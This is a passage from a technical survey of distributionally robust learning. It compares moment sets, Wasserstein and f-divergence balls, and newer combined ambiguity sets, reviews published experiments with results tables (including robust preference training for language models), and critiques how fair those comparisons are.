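Subramanyam and colleagues suggest choosing a distance under which nearby events are about equally likely and rarer events lie further from the normal state. They apply this to network planning, where a planner chooses the capacity of each link before learning which nodes will fail. In a small example with three unreliable nodes, they measured distance by the number of nodes whose state differs. A ball of radius 0.001 then gave much better plans than the ordinary method of optimising for the observed failures alone.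 When every change counted as the same distance, however small or large, no radius beat the ordinary method, because the worst-case distribution added weight only to the failure of the whole network. A clinic that treated all changes to a patient's record as equally distant would risk the same problem, since the worst-case distribution would add weight only to the single most damaging patient.

Strict costs can also exclude the true distribution $p^*$ from the ball. An infinite cost for changes in age keeps the mix of ages the same as in the sample, just as an infinite $\kappa$ fixes the share of each label, so the ball almost certainly excludes $p^*$. A high but finite cost avoids this, but it penalizes the age coefficient more than an infinite cost does.

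## What experiments show on unchanged and changed data

Most experiments on robust classifiers compare one kind of ambiguity set with ordinary training. Mazuelas and colleagues compared two kinds, moment sets and Wasserstein balls, on ten small datasets whose training and test examples come from the same source.

### Moment sets and Wasserstein balls on unchanged data

The datasets come from the UCI repository, a public collection, and contain between 270 and 1,055 examples each. Mazuelas and colleagues split each dataset at random 20 times, trained on 80% of the examples and measured the error on the rest. All the methods used a Gaussian kernel, which scores the similarity of two inputs by their distance, with a width chosen from 20 candidates. For the support vector machine, the standard method used for comparison, they chose the width by ten-fold cross-validation. For the robust methods,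 they chose the width that gave the lowest error bound in training. The table also includes the error of a rule that always predicts the most common label.

| Dataset | Commonest label | Support vector machine | Wasserstein logistic regression | MRC | Deterministic MRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Heart | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Liver | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
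| Blood | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Credit | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Ion | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| QSAR | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Mammographic | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Audit | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The deterministic minimax risk classifier (MRC) had a lower error than Wasserstein logistic regression on eight datasets, the same error on Ion and a higher error on Audit. Its error was always within 0.01 of the support vector machine's, a difference of less than one patient in Haberman's test sets of about 61 patients. Robust training therefore brought no clear gain in accuracy on unchanged data. It saved computation, because choosing the width by a bound takes one training run per candidate width instead of the ten needed for ten-fold cross-validation.

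The comparison with the Wasserstein method is harder to interpret. Mazuelas and colleagues fixed its radius at 0.003 for every dataset, following the 2015 paper that introduced Wasserstein logistic regression, although their own tests show that the method needs a different radius for each dataset. On Haberman, Liver and Blood, it made more errors than always predicting the most common label. Too large a radius usually pushes a classifier towards ignoring its inputs, so the radius was more likely too small, which makes the bound unreliable for choosing the kernel width. The two methods also used different losses, the logistic loss for the Wasserstein ball and the 0-1 loss for the moment set. The experiment therefore compares two complete methods that differ in several ways besides the shape of the set.

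The clearest advantage of the moment sets was their error bounds, which differed from the actual error by about 0.05 for MRCs and 0.1 for the deterministic versions, although a gap of 0.1 is still large for a classifier whose error is 0.07. The Wasserstein bounds were much less reliable at the fixed radius. Mazuelas and colleagues also computed PAC-Bayes bounds, an older kind of guarantee, for the support vector machine, and these were much looser.

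Mazuelas and colleagues also ran a test on two larger datasets, training on 1,000 examples at a time and using the full datasets to calculate how far each estimated average was from the true one. Setting the tolerances to these actual errors, which a real user could not know, gave about the same classification error as the usual tolerances based on sample variances. Knowing the sampling errors more accurately would therefore have improved the classifier very little on these two datasets.

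### When the mix of groups changes

Hu and colleagues compared their proposed method, in which the adversary must give every example in a group the same weight, with ordinary training (ERM) and with a method whose adversary weights each example separately. All three methods trained linear classifiers with the cross-entropy loss. The two robust methods used a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.5. The groups were either the classes or finer categories within them, such as single digits in a task that sorts the ten digits into two classes.

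Hu and colleagues computed both the ordinary error and the error under the worst change in group shares that the same ball allows, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table gives five of their twelve comparisons, in percent.

| Data and groups | Ordinary error: ERM | Separate weights | Group weights | Worst-case error: ERM | Separate weights | Group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
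| Adult, classes | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Blood, classes | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| MNIST, finer categories | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |
| Letter, finer categories | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |

Separate weights gave a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve comparisons and a higher worst-case error in nine. This agrees with the theory that a ball over separate weights amounts to a steeper loss, which makes training more sensitive to outliers. Group weights lowered the worst-case error in eleven comparisons and nearly tied in the other, Satimage with classes as groups.

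Protection against changes in the data reduces accuracy when nothing changes, by an amount that varies a great deal. On Adult, group weights add 3.4 points to the ordinary error and take 11.3 points off the worst-case error. If the only possibilities are no change and the worst change, the weights lower the expected error when the worst change has a probability above about 23%. On Letter, that threshold is 65%.

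The test favours group weights because Hu and colleagues scored every method by the quantity that group weights minimise, using the same groups, divergence and radius. They also left out a simple baseline, ordinary training with each group weighted equally. They computed the changes in group shares rather than observing them, so the experiment shows that the method achieves its objective on new examples, but not that real populations change in this way.

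### Real changes in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied real changes in census and traffic data by training classifiers on data from one place or year and testing them on data from another. Their benchmark covers 22 methods, including robust training, tree ensembles and methods for unbalanced classes, with more than 86,000 configurations in total.

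They also estimated how much of each loss of accuracy came from a change in the inputs, such as an older population, and how much came from a change in the relation between inputs and labels, such as lower earnings for people with the same education and job. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of places or years, and in 87% of these pairs the changed relation accounted for more than half of the fall.

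The last column of the next table shows how well a configuration's accuracy on the old data predicts its accuracy on the new data. It gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that a straight-line fit explains.

| Task and change | Fall in accuracy (points) | Due to a changed relation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
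| Public health cover, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last change by sampling different age groups in California, because changes that mainly affected the inputs were rare. When the relation between inputs and labels changes a lot, the configuration that does best on the old data may do badly on the new data, so cross-validation on the old data is a poor way to choose a radius, a model or even a method.

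Robust methods had no general advantage in this benchmark. Their accuracy varied widely with their settings, and the ranking of methods changed from one shift to another. Tree ensembles were competitive, but they also lost a lot of accuracy on the new data. In a 2025 revision of the paper, Liu and colleagues conclude that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that model type and tuning mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

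One likely reason is that the worst case in the ball differs from the change that occurs. An f-divergence adversary reweights pairs of inputs and labels, so it can change the relation between them. But it changes that relation for people on whom the classifier's loss is high, and they may not be the people whose incomes differ most between California and Puerto Rico.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) also reports discouraging results on 15 two-class tasks from fields such as finance, education and healthcare, each with its own change between training and test data. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between accuracy on unchanged and changed data, but they lost accuracy on the unchanged data. A narrower gap is not necessarily an improvement. For example, a classifier whose accuracy falls from 84% to 79% has half the gap of one that falls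 from 90% to 80%, but it is less accurate on both unchanged and changed data.

For the income task, Liu and colleagues added the census variable for how well a person speaks English, which narrowed the accuracy gap between California and Puerto Rico in a way no choice of set had. Accuracy stayed at about 82% in California and rose from 71.4% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico, so the gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Reweighting the original Californian records could not have supplied this information. Liu and colleagues also found that a small validation sample from the new population helps a great deal, which is consistent with the low values of $R^2$ in the table.

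These results come from tabular data, where important variables are often missing. They do not contradict the gains that Sagawa and colleagues found on photographs with strongly regularised networks and known groups. An image usually contains most of the information needed to label it, so Liu and colleagues expect the relation between inputs and labels to change less often in image data.

### Perturbed prompts and changed preferences in a language model

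*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies a version of adversarial training, the fixed-budget form of a Wasserstein ball, to language models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the preferred answer labelled. The DPO loss is the logistic loss of the margin $m$, which measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one.

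TPO gives the adversary three powers, each with its own limit. It can change the shares of groups of prompts within a total variation ball. It can move the numerical representation of each prompt, called its embedding, while keeping the answers fixed. And it can flip each preference label with probability up to $\rho$, which changes the loss to

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\max(0,m).$$

The extra term resembles the one that label flips add to Wasserstein logistic regression, but here each pair has its own limit instead of sharing one budget. For $\rho$ below one half, the loss is smallest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or about 2.9 when $\rho=0.05$. The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

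Jian and Yang trained two small models on preferences about texts that express emotions. For the tests, they replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, changed the shares of six groups of texts, changed the reward function that decides which answer is better, or did all three at once. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which Qwen2.5-0.5B favoured the right answer, first on average and then for the worst group. WDPO, an earlier method, puts a single Wasserstein ball around the whole preference distribution.

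| Method | Unchanged | Changed group shares | Synonyms | Changed preferences | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 / 77.8 | 81.8 / 76.2 | 83.2 / 77.0 | 82.9 / 78.2 | 82.6 / 76.4 |
| WDPO | 84.9 / 84.1 | 82.7 / 78.9 | 85.1 / 82.2 | 84.0 / 81.5 | 84.2 / 78.8 |
| TPO, group shares only | 84.9 / 77.3 | 83.0 / 76.8 | 83.5 / 78.3 | 82.3 / 79.2 | 82.1 / 76.1 |
| TPO, moved prompts only | 85.9 / 83.8 | 82.8 / 80.4 | 84.7 / 81.1 | 85.0 / 83.0 | 84.4 / 79.7 |
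| TPO, label flips only | 85.6 / 78.3 | 82.8 / 78.0 | 84.3 / 79.8 | 83.3 / 80.0 | 83.2 / 76.1 |
| TPO, all three | 87.0 / 85.1 | 84.6 / 81.7 | 85.5 / 82.6 | 85.4 / 82.3 | 85.3 / 79.9 |

Moving the prompt embeddings helped against synonym substitutions, as expected of a transport method. It also helped the worst group more than group weights did when the group shares changed, and more than label flips did when the preferences changed. So a set's benefit does not show that it describes the change correctly. Moving the embeddings may act as a general form of regularisation. Or, because Jian and Yang formed the groups by clustering the embeddings of prompts and answers, a moved prompt may often resemble prompts from a neighbouring group.

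WDPO's results depended on the model. On Qwen it beat DPO under every kind of change, but lost two points of average accuracy on unchanged data. On LLaMA-3.2-1B it was behind DPO almost everywhere, and under all three changes its average accuracy was 86.7%, against 87.4% for DPO. The full TPO method had the highest average accuracy in every setting on both models. However, TPO has three limits to tune, and all the changes tested were artificial.

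In a separate test, Jian and Yang flipped some training labels but kept the test labels clean. When the flips were random, rDPO did best; its loss is designed to correct for random flips. When an attacker flipped the pairs with the largest margins, TPO did best at the higher corruption rates. This is consistent with TPO's loss, which discourages the model from becoming very confident about any pair.

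On general benchmarks, the largest gain was in following instructions, where an eight-billion-parameter model scored 75.4 with DPO and 79.6 with TPO at $\rho=0.005$. With TPO at $\rho=0$ it scored 77.6, so about half of the gain came without label flips. On the other five benchmarks, TPO at $\rho=0.005$ scored 0 to 1.2 points higher than DPO.

### Tasks that drift

A clinic that retrains its classifier every month gets a small new sample each time and accumulates older samples from slightly different populations. Pooling all the records hides those differences, but using only the latest month discards most of the data. Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano (2025), in *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees*, use moment sets for this problem because a learner can track an average over time without estimating the whole distribution.

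They assume that each true average takes a random step between one task and the next. Let $s$ be the expected squared error of the old estimate, $d$ the expected squared change since then, and $v/n$ the sampling variance of the average in the new sample. The best linear update, known as the Kalman filter, moves the old estimate towards the new sample mean by the fraction

$$\eta=\frac{s+d}{s+d+v/n},$$

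and the squared error of the result is $(1-\eta)(s+d)$.

Suppose that $s=0.0004$, $d=0.0005$, and that 100 new patients give a sampling variance of 0.0009. The fraction is then one half and the new squared error is 0.00045, the same as 200 new patients would give without any history. If no new patients are available, the estimate stays the same, its squared error rises to 0.0009 and the interval around it widens. The learner therefore has a moment set even for a population it has not sampled.

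Every average has its own $d$, so the share of ill patients can adapt quickly while the typical test result of healthy patients adapts slowly. Many older methods use a single learning rate or time window for everything.

Álvarez and colleagues tested the moment-set method on twelve datasets with real or gradual changes, including electricity prices, spam and photographs from different periods. On six, the learner had to classify each task using only earlier tasks. On the other six, it also had data from the current task and could use later tasks to improve its classifiers for earlier ones. The method had the lowest error on all twelve datasets with 100 examples per task, and on eight with ten examples per task.

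On portraits from school yearbooks with ten examples per task, the method's error was 14.2%, compared with 38.6% for the best of three competing methods. On power supply data, its error was higher than the best competitor's with ten examples (40.3% against 34.3%) but lower with 100 examples (29.0% against 33.1%).

In a control experiment to test the assumption of gradual change, Álvarez and colleagues rotated images of digits by a random angle for each task, so that consecutive tasks were not especially similar. With ten examples per task, their method had an error of 44.1%, the highest of the four methods, while the best competitor had 19.3%. With 100 examples per task, the errors were 24.7% and 18.3%. The method's advantage on the other datasets therefore depends on gradual change.

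It is less clear how much the worst-case training contributed. The competing methods ran with default settings, and none used the tracked averages. An ordinary classifier trained on the same averages might have done nearly as well. Álvarez and colleagues argue that f-divergence and Wasserstein balls are hard to construct when the distribution keeps changing, but they did not test either kind.

### Labels from imperfect rules

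A company with thousands of film reviews and nobody to label them can still write rough rules, such as calling a review positive if it contains the word "great". The rules conflict, some give no label for most reviews, and some tend to make the same mistakes as others. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) builds a moment set from what is known about the rules.

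The set contains every assignment of label probabilities to the reviews that is consistent with certain averages. One average is how often two rules disagree, which can be computed without labels, so its tolerance is zero. The method estimates each rule's error rate from 100 labelled examples. The averages also constrain one another. If a rule errs on 10% of the reviews and disagrees with another rule on 15%, the other rule's error rate must lie between 5% and 25%.

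The adversary controls only the labels, because the reviews are fixed. Fixing the inputs normally excludes the true distribution from the set, but here the aim is to label these particular reviews, so the set can contain the correct labels, and it does if every average lies within its tolerance. The method can then calculate the smallest and largest possible share of positive labels in any group of reviews. If conflicting estimates leave the set empty, the method widens the tolerances until the set contains the labels given by a majority vote of the rules.

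The predictions minimise the worst-case logarithmic loss. Their logarithmic loss was the lowest or tied for the lowest on all eight datasets, in a comparison with six other ways of combining the rules. Their share of wrong labels was the lowest on two datasets, tied for the lowest on five and 0.01 above the lowest on the other. On one dataset of text messages, 8% of their labels were wrong, compared with 32% for a majority vote.

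The fairest comparison is with AMCL, an earlier minimax method, because it used the 100 labelled examples and most of the other competitors did not. On the two datasets where every rule gives a label, the two methods had nearly equal error rates, with 0.01 and 0.02 on one and 0.37 each on the other. The large differences came on datasets where rules may abstain. AMCL cannot represent abstentions, so the researchers replaced the missing labels with random ones. On the text messages, AMCL then had an error rate of 0.45, against 0.08 for the new method. Both methods guard against a worst case, so the gain seems to come mainly from features that describe the rules more accurately.

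### Comparisons that are missing

None of these studies trains classifiers over all three kinds of set on the same data. Mazuelas and colleagues did not test an f-divergence ball, and Hu and colleagues compared f-divergence balls only with ordinary training. Jian and Yang mention KLDPO, a Kullback-Leibler counterpart of WDPO, but did not include it in their experiments, so they do not compare reweighting preferences with moving them.

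Running all three methods with the logistic loss would not be enough to distinguish moment constraints from Wasserstein balls. With two classes, a moment set can fix the inputs to those in the sample and use the same tolerance on every average, while a Wasserstein ball of order 1 can fix the labels and measure distance by the largest change in any one feature. Both methods then minimise the average logistic loss plus a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights, and they produce the same classifier if the tolerance equals the radius. To separate them, an experiment has to allow the moment set to include inputs outside the sample, or use the 0-1 loss for both methods.

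A useful test would give every method the same features and tuning budget, then separately change each dataset's group shares, its inputs, and the relation between inputs and labels. It would report separate results for ambiguity-set sizes chosen on the old data and on a small sample of the new data, since Liu and colleagues found that this choice matters a lot.

The experiments on the two applications of estimated averages also omit an obvious comparison. For drifting tasks, one could put a Wasserstein ball around last month's sample and set its radius from earlier month-to-month changes. For imperfect rules, one could put a ball around the 100 labelled examples or around the labels from a majority vote.

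## Sets that combine the three ideas

All three kinds of set limit how far averages can drift from their values in the sample, and they differ in which averages they limit and how tightly. A polyhedral moment set limits a finite list, the features. By the theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius $r$ contains exactly the distributions $p$ for which

$$\big|\mathbb E_p[g]-\mathbb E_{\hat p_n}[g]\big|\ \le\ r\times(\text{steepest slope of } g)$$

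for every function $g$ of the data with a limited slope. It is therefore a moment set with infinitely many constraints. A chi-square ball of radius $\rho$ has the same form, with a tolerance of $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of $g$. Total variation belongs to both families. It is an f-divergence, and it also limits the average of every bounded function in proportion to its range.

The dual problems then have a common form too. The learner looks for a function $g$ that lies on or above the loss $\ell$ everywhere the adversary can put probability, and under mild conditions

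$$\text{worst-case risk}=\min_{g\ge\ell}\Big\{\frac1n\sum_i g(z_i)+\text{price of } g\Big\}.$$

| Set | Functions available as $g$ | Price of $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Polyhedral moment set | A constant plus a combination of the features | Tolerances times absolute coefficients |
| Chi-square ball | Any function on the training examples | $\sqrt\rho$ times its standard deviation |
| Total variation ball that admits new points | Any bounded function | $\rho$ times its range |
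| Wasserstein ball, order 1 | Any function with a limited slope | $r$ times its steepest slope |

For the 100 patients in the worked example, the best function for the Wasserstein ball is 1 for misclassified patients, falls to 0 at a signed distance of 0.25 and stays at 0 beyond that. A moment set that constrains only the mean of the signed distance $s$ allows only straight lines, and the best one is $1-s$. This is why the worst-case error was 0.40 for the moment set and 0.30 for the Wasserstein ball. Keeping only a finite list of functions simplifies the problem but enlarges the set.

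Mazuelas and colleagues use narrow intervals with a half-width of 0.3 standard errors. A chi-square ball of radius $0.09/n$ lets the mean of every function move by that same amount. Their moment set contains this ball, but it also contains populations that include patients outside the sample, because it constrains only the means of the features.

### Kernel balls

A kernel ball limits how far the averages of certain functions can move from their sample values. These functions are weighted sums of the kernel's similarities to fixed points, and the average of each can move by at most the radius times the function's norm in the kernel's function space. The corresponding distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, is computed only from average similarities within and between two distributions. With a Gaussian kernel, the expected squared distance between the sample and $p^*$ is at most $1/n$ in any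 dimension. For 1,000 patients the distance is typically about 0.03, whereas a Wasserstein ball in ten dimensions needed a radius on the order of 0.5 to contain $p^*$.

The weakness is that the distance barely depends on how far a patient moves, because a Gaussian similarity cannot fall below zero. Moving a share $s$ of the population adds at most $\sqrt2\,s$ to the distance, whatever the destination. A radius of 0.032 therefore lets the adversary move about 2% of patients anywhere.

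Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested a kernel method and others on coffee-shop orders. The shop had five weeks of reliable sales for one coffee and corrupted records for four others. The kernel method lost 118 to 188 a day, depending on the coffee, and took 19 to 32 minutes to solve, while the best method earned 31 to 40 a day and took 19 seconds. The kernel method's worst case concentrated on the largest demands in the data. The test does not isolate the effect of the kernel, because the kernel method also combined the five sources differently, and it involved inventory rather than classification.

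### Reweighting and moving under one budget

An f-divergence ball cannot introduce new patients, and a Wasserstein ball represents a change in the mix of patients awkwardly. Birrell and Shen study a set that allows both changes. The adversary first reweights the sample $\hat p_n$ into some distribution $q$, then moves $q$ to $p$. The two costs share one budget:

$$\min_q\big\{D_f(q\,\|\,\hat p_n)+C(q,p)\big\}\le r,$$

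where $D_f$ is the f-divergence and $C$ the transport cost. The dual is the one for an f-divergence ball with each loss replaced by the loss after the best move, $\ell_i^\lambda=\sup_z\{\ell(z)-\lambda c(z,z_i)\}$. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence it is

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i^\lambda/\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

With a radius of 0.05 and a transport cost equal to the distance moved, the worst-case error for the 100 patients is about 0.31. Moving points alone gives 0.30, and reweighting alone gives 0.21. If every distance is ten times larger, moving points no longer raises the error, and the combined worst case falls to 0.21, the same as for reweighting alone. The designer therefore has to choose how to scale distance relative to reweighting, as well as the radius.

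In training, the learner searches for a damaging change to each example and then gives more weight to the changed examples with the highest losses. According to Birrell and Shen, this weighting improved several standard forms of adversarial training in earlier experiments. The weighting also introduces the same mini-batch bias that f-divergence balls have.

*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, by Blanchet, Kuhn, Li and Taskesen, gives a more general construction. Each patient starts with a record and a weight of 1, and a transport plan may change both, at a transport cost, as long as the weights still average 1. The set becomes a Wasserstein ball if the weights can't change, and an f-divergence ball if the records can't.

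The framework also allows conditional moment constraints, which restrict averages separately for different starting records. The designer can, for example, require that each patient's new inputs average to the old ones, so that the adversary can spread out a patient's probability but not move its mean. Take a linear model with squared loss, and let $\Delta$ be the change in a patient's input. Since $\Delta$ averages zero for each patient, the expected loss rises by $\mathbb E[(\theta^\top\Delta)^2]$. If the mean squared length of the moves is at most $r^2$, the worst-case risk is the average squared error plus $r^2\|\theta\|^2$. This is the ridge regression objective, and an ordinary Wasserstein ball does not produce its squared penalty.

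Such a constraint needs a separate multiplier for every starting record, so for a continuous reference distribution the multiplier becomes a function. Blanchet and co-authors proved duality for compact data spaces and conjectured that the general theorem fails without compactness. Chen and Roth (2026), in *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport*, give other sufficient conditions. Their proof repairs a plan that slightly violates the constraints by mixing in a small amount of another plan. Duality holds if such a repair is always possible and if rare, very large losses do not magnify its effect. They also give an example where repair is impossible and duality fails. Their applications are resource allocation and reliability, so the paper does not test the framework on classification.

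### Sinkhorn balls

The worst case in a Wasserstein ball usually puts its probability on a few isolated points. A Sinkhorn ball adds an entropy term to the transport cost, with a coefficient $\varepsilon$, which forces the adversary to spread probability out. One can picture a cloud $Q_i$ around each training example, with density proportional to $e^{-c(z,z_i)/\varepsilon}$. For squared Euclidean cost and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the cloud is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The adversary may reweight the points within each cloud, and the Kullback-Leibler divergences from the clouds share a single budget. The dual is

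$$\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\bar r+\frac{\lambda\varepsilon}{n}\sum_i\log\mathbb E_{z\sim Q_i}\big[e^{\ell(z)/(\lambda\varepsilon)}\big]\Big\},$$

where $\bar r$ is the budget that remains after forming the clouds.

Unlike an ordinary Kullback-Leibler ball, this set keeps the total weight of each cloud at $1/n$. It can protect against blurred measurements, but not against a change in the share of older patients unless the clouds overlap. Entropic smoothing replaces the search for the worst point with random draws, but the learner has to tune $\varepsilon$ as well as the radius. A small $\varepsilon$ brings back the isolated points and makes the draws noisy, while a large one blurs the data before the adversary acts.

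### Letting a generator define what is plausible

A cloud around an image mostly contains noisy copies of that image, not other ways of writing the same digit. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, restrict the adversary to distributions that a generative network can produce. The network's reconstruction loss $J$, a measure of how badly it reproduces the training data, must stay below a budget:

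$$\min_h\ \max_{\theta:\,J(\theta)\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P_\theta}[\ell(h,z)].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the generator's parameters and $P_\theta$ the distribution of the data it generates. Wen and Yang show that limiting $J$ also limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the original distribution from $P_\theta$, up to terms that do not depend on $\theta$. With the distributions in that order, the adversary can produce new examples, though how realistic they are depends on the network.

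The algorithm generates examples, uses a method from reinforcement learning to make those with high losses more likely, and raises a penalty whenever $J$ exceeds the budget. There is no convex dual to solve, and the algorithm provably converges to an approximate stationary point.

Wen and Yang trained a small classifier on 4,096 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on MNIST, on postal digits from USPS and on corrupted versions of both. The table gives accuracy in percent. DRAGEN, an earlier method, puts a Wasserstein ball in the generator's internal representation.

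| Method | MNIST | USPS | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | 86.9 | 63.9 | 65.3 |
| Wasserstein ball | 85.7 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| DRAGEN | 82.7 | 64.1 | 68.3 |
| Generative set | 85.3 | 71.8 | 71.5 |

The gain on USPS is large, and performance on MNIST barely falls. DRAGEN used the same generator architecture, so access to a generator does not explain the whole difference. But the classifier had only eight hidden neurons, and a larger network might benefit less. In a separate test on forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity, the generative set again had the lowest average error, but the Kullback-Leibler ball beat the Wasserstein ball, reversing their order in the classification test. Training the forecaster took 1,897 seconds with a diffusion model as the generator and 494 with a smaller autoencoder, compared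 with 143 for ordinary training.

### A transport budget for each region

A single transport budget lets the adversary spend everything on the patients closest to the decision boundary. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the data space into regions and give each region $k$ its own budget $r_k$ for moving the examples that start there. The dual has one multiplier per region:

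$$\min_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K\ge0}\ \sum_k\lambda_kr_k+\frac1n\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}\sup_z\{\ell(z)-\lambda_kd(z,z_i)\}.$$

Suppose the 40 patients within 0.25 of the boundary form one region and the 60 at a distance of 1 form another, and the budget of 0.05 is split in proportion to their numbers. The adversary can then move eight nearby patients with a budget of 0.02 and three distant ones with a budget of 0.03. The worst-case error falls from 0.30 to 0.21.

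Papagoudis and Boskos tested the idea on choosing sites for two fire stations. They sized both kinds of set so that each contained the true distribution with about 70% probability. Over 100 samples, local budgets led to a lower true cost than a single budget in 93% of cases for one station and 68% for the other. The local budgets did better because they limited changes in the area that mattered for each station, even though the three added up to more than the single budget (0.404 against 0.319).

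To find these sizes, the researchers assumed that the true distribution belonged to a known family with a few parameters. They left finite-sample guarantees and the choice of regions to future work. Choosing regions is harder for a classifier than for a fire station, because the region that matters is near the decision boundary, which isn't known before training.

### Arbitrary contamination within a bulk region

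A designer may want protection against a small share of entirely arbitrary data. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case risk is then infinite. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, avoid this by confining the arbitrary share $\varepsilon$ to a region that contains most of the population. (A credal set is a closed convex set of plausible distributions.) The worst-case risk is

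$$(1-\varepsilon)\times(\text{average loss in the region})+\varepsilon\times(\text{highest loss in the region}).$$

The learner fits the shape of the region, such as an ellipsoid, on part of the sample and sets its size on the rest. With 1,000 patients for the second step and 95% confidence, the method can certify a region that misses at most 4.3% of the population. Chen and colleagues recommend leaving about ten of these patients outside the region, which raises the certified limit to about 5.3%. They bound the loss outside the region separately, but that bound depends on quantities that cannot be determined from training data alone.

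For a linear classifier with hinge loss, an ellipsoid with centre $\mu$, covariance $\Sigma$ and size $t$, and labels that can change, the highest loss is

$$1+|\theta^\top\mu|+t\,\|\Sigma^{1/2}\theta\|_2.$$

The last term resembles a Wasserstein penalty, except that it scales each measurement according to the spread of the data. The method helps much less under the 0-1 loss. The highest loss is 1 for every deterministic classifier that can err in the region, so the worst-case error ranks these classifiers by their ordinary error there, much as an f-divergence ball does.

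Chen and colleagues tested a classification version on the task of recognising toxic online comments. The adversary could change the shares of known groups and add contamination. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column shows the worst result over 16 combinations of identity and label.

| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.1 | 2.2 |
| CVaR | 83.5 | 23.0 |
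| Chi-square ball | 79.8 | 24.7 |
| Group shares only | 77.0 | 45.6 |
| Group shares and contamination | 82.8 | 51.6 |

Adding contamination improved both figures compared with changing only the group shares. Training on group shares after removing examples outside the region did not help, so the gain came from the contamination term. Still, 51.6% is barely better than random guessing, which would be right half the time in every group.

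In a regression test on California house prices, the method was faster than a Wasserstein ball and had a lower mean error in a new region, about 107,000 dollars compared with 123,000. However, it trained on draws from a distribution fitted to the data, which may account for part of the gain. The designer must choose the region's shape and $\varepsilon$, and the right $\varepsilon$ depends on deployment data that the learner does not have.

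### Intersecting sets from several sources

Different sources of information can rule out different populations. A bank might have average incomes and default rates from one source and a table of repayment histories from another. Şen and colleagues train against the distributions that belong to every source's ambiguity set. If each of two sets has 95% coverage, their intersection has at least 90%.

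The difficulty is computational. For Wasserstein balls around several samples, the exact problem has to consider every combination of one example from each, which is a million combinations for three samples of 100. Even deciding whether the balls have a distribution in common is NP-hard in general. The dual splits the loss into functions $g_1,\dots,g_K$, one per set:

$$\min_{g_1+\dots+g_K\ge\ell}\ \sum_k\ \max_{p\in\mathcal U_k}\mathbb E_p[g_k].$$

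Şen and colleagues bound the worst-case risk over the intersection from above by solving a separate worst-case problem for each set. They give each set a fixed share of the loss plus a quadratic function of the data, with the quadratic functions adding up to zero. This shifts the dependence on a feature to the set that tightly constrains its average.

They tested this on records of credit card clients, using only noisy summary statistics to train a neural network to predict default. A moment set used 134 averages of the numerical features, their products and the label. A second set required the distribution of the label and categories such as repayment status to lie in a total variation ball around a histogram. The table shows the percentage by which each method's cross-entropy on new clients exceeded that of a network trained on the hidden records.

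| Hidden records | Moment set | Histogram set | Average of the two worst cases | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 44.7 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 37.8 |
| 6,000 | 31.9 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 18.4 |
| 18,000 | 24.1 | 8.1 | 25.6 | 5.6 |

Beyond a certain point, more records barely help the moment set, because its adversary can still rearrange the repayment histories, which contain most of the predictive information. The histogram set fixes the histories but does not constrain the numerical features. Averaging the two worst cases lets each adversary exploit what its own set omits, whereas the intersection constrains both the histories and the numerical features.

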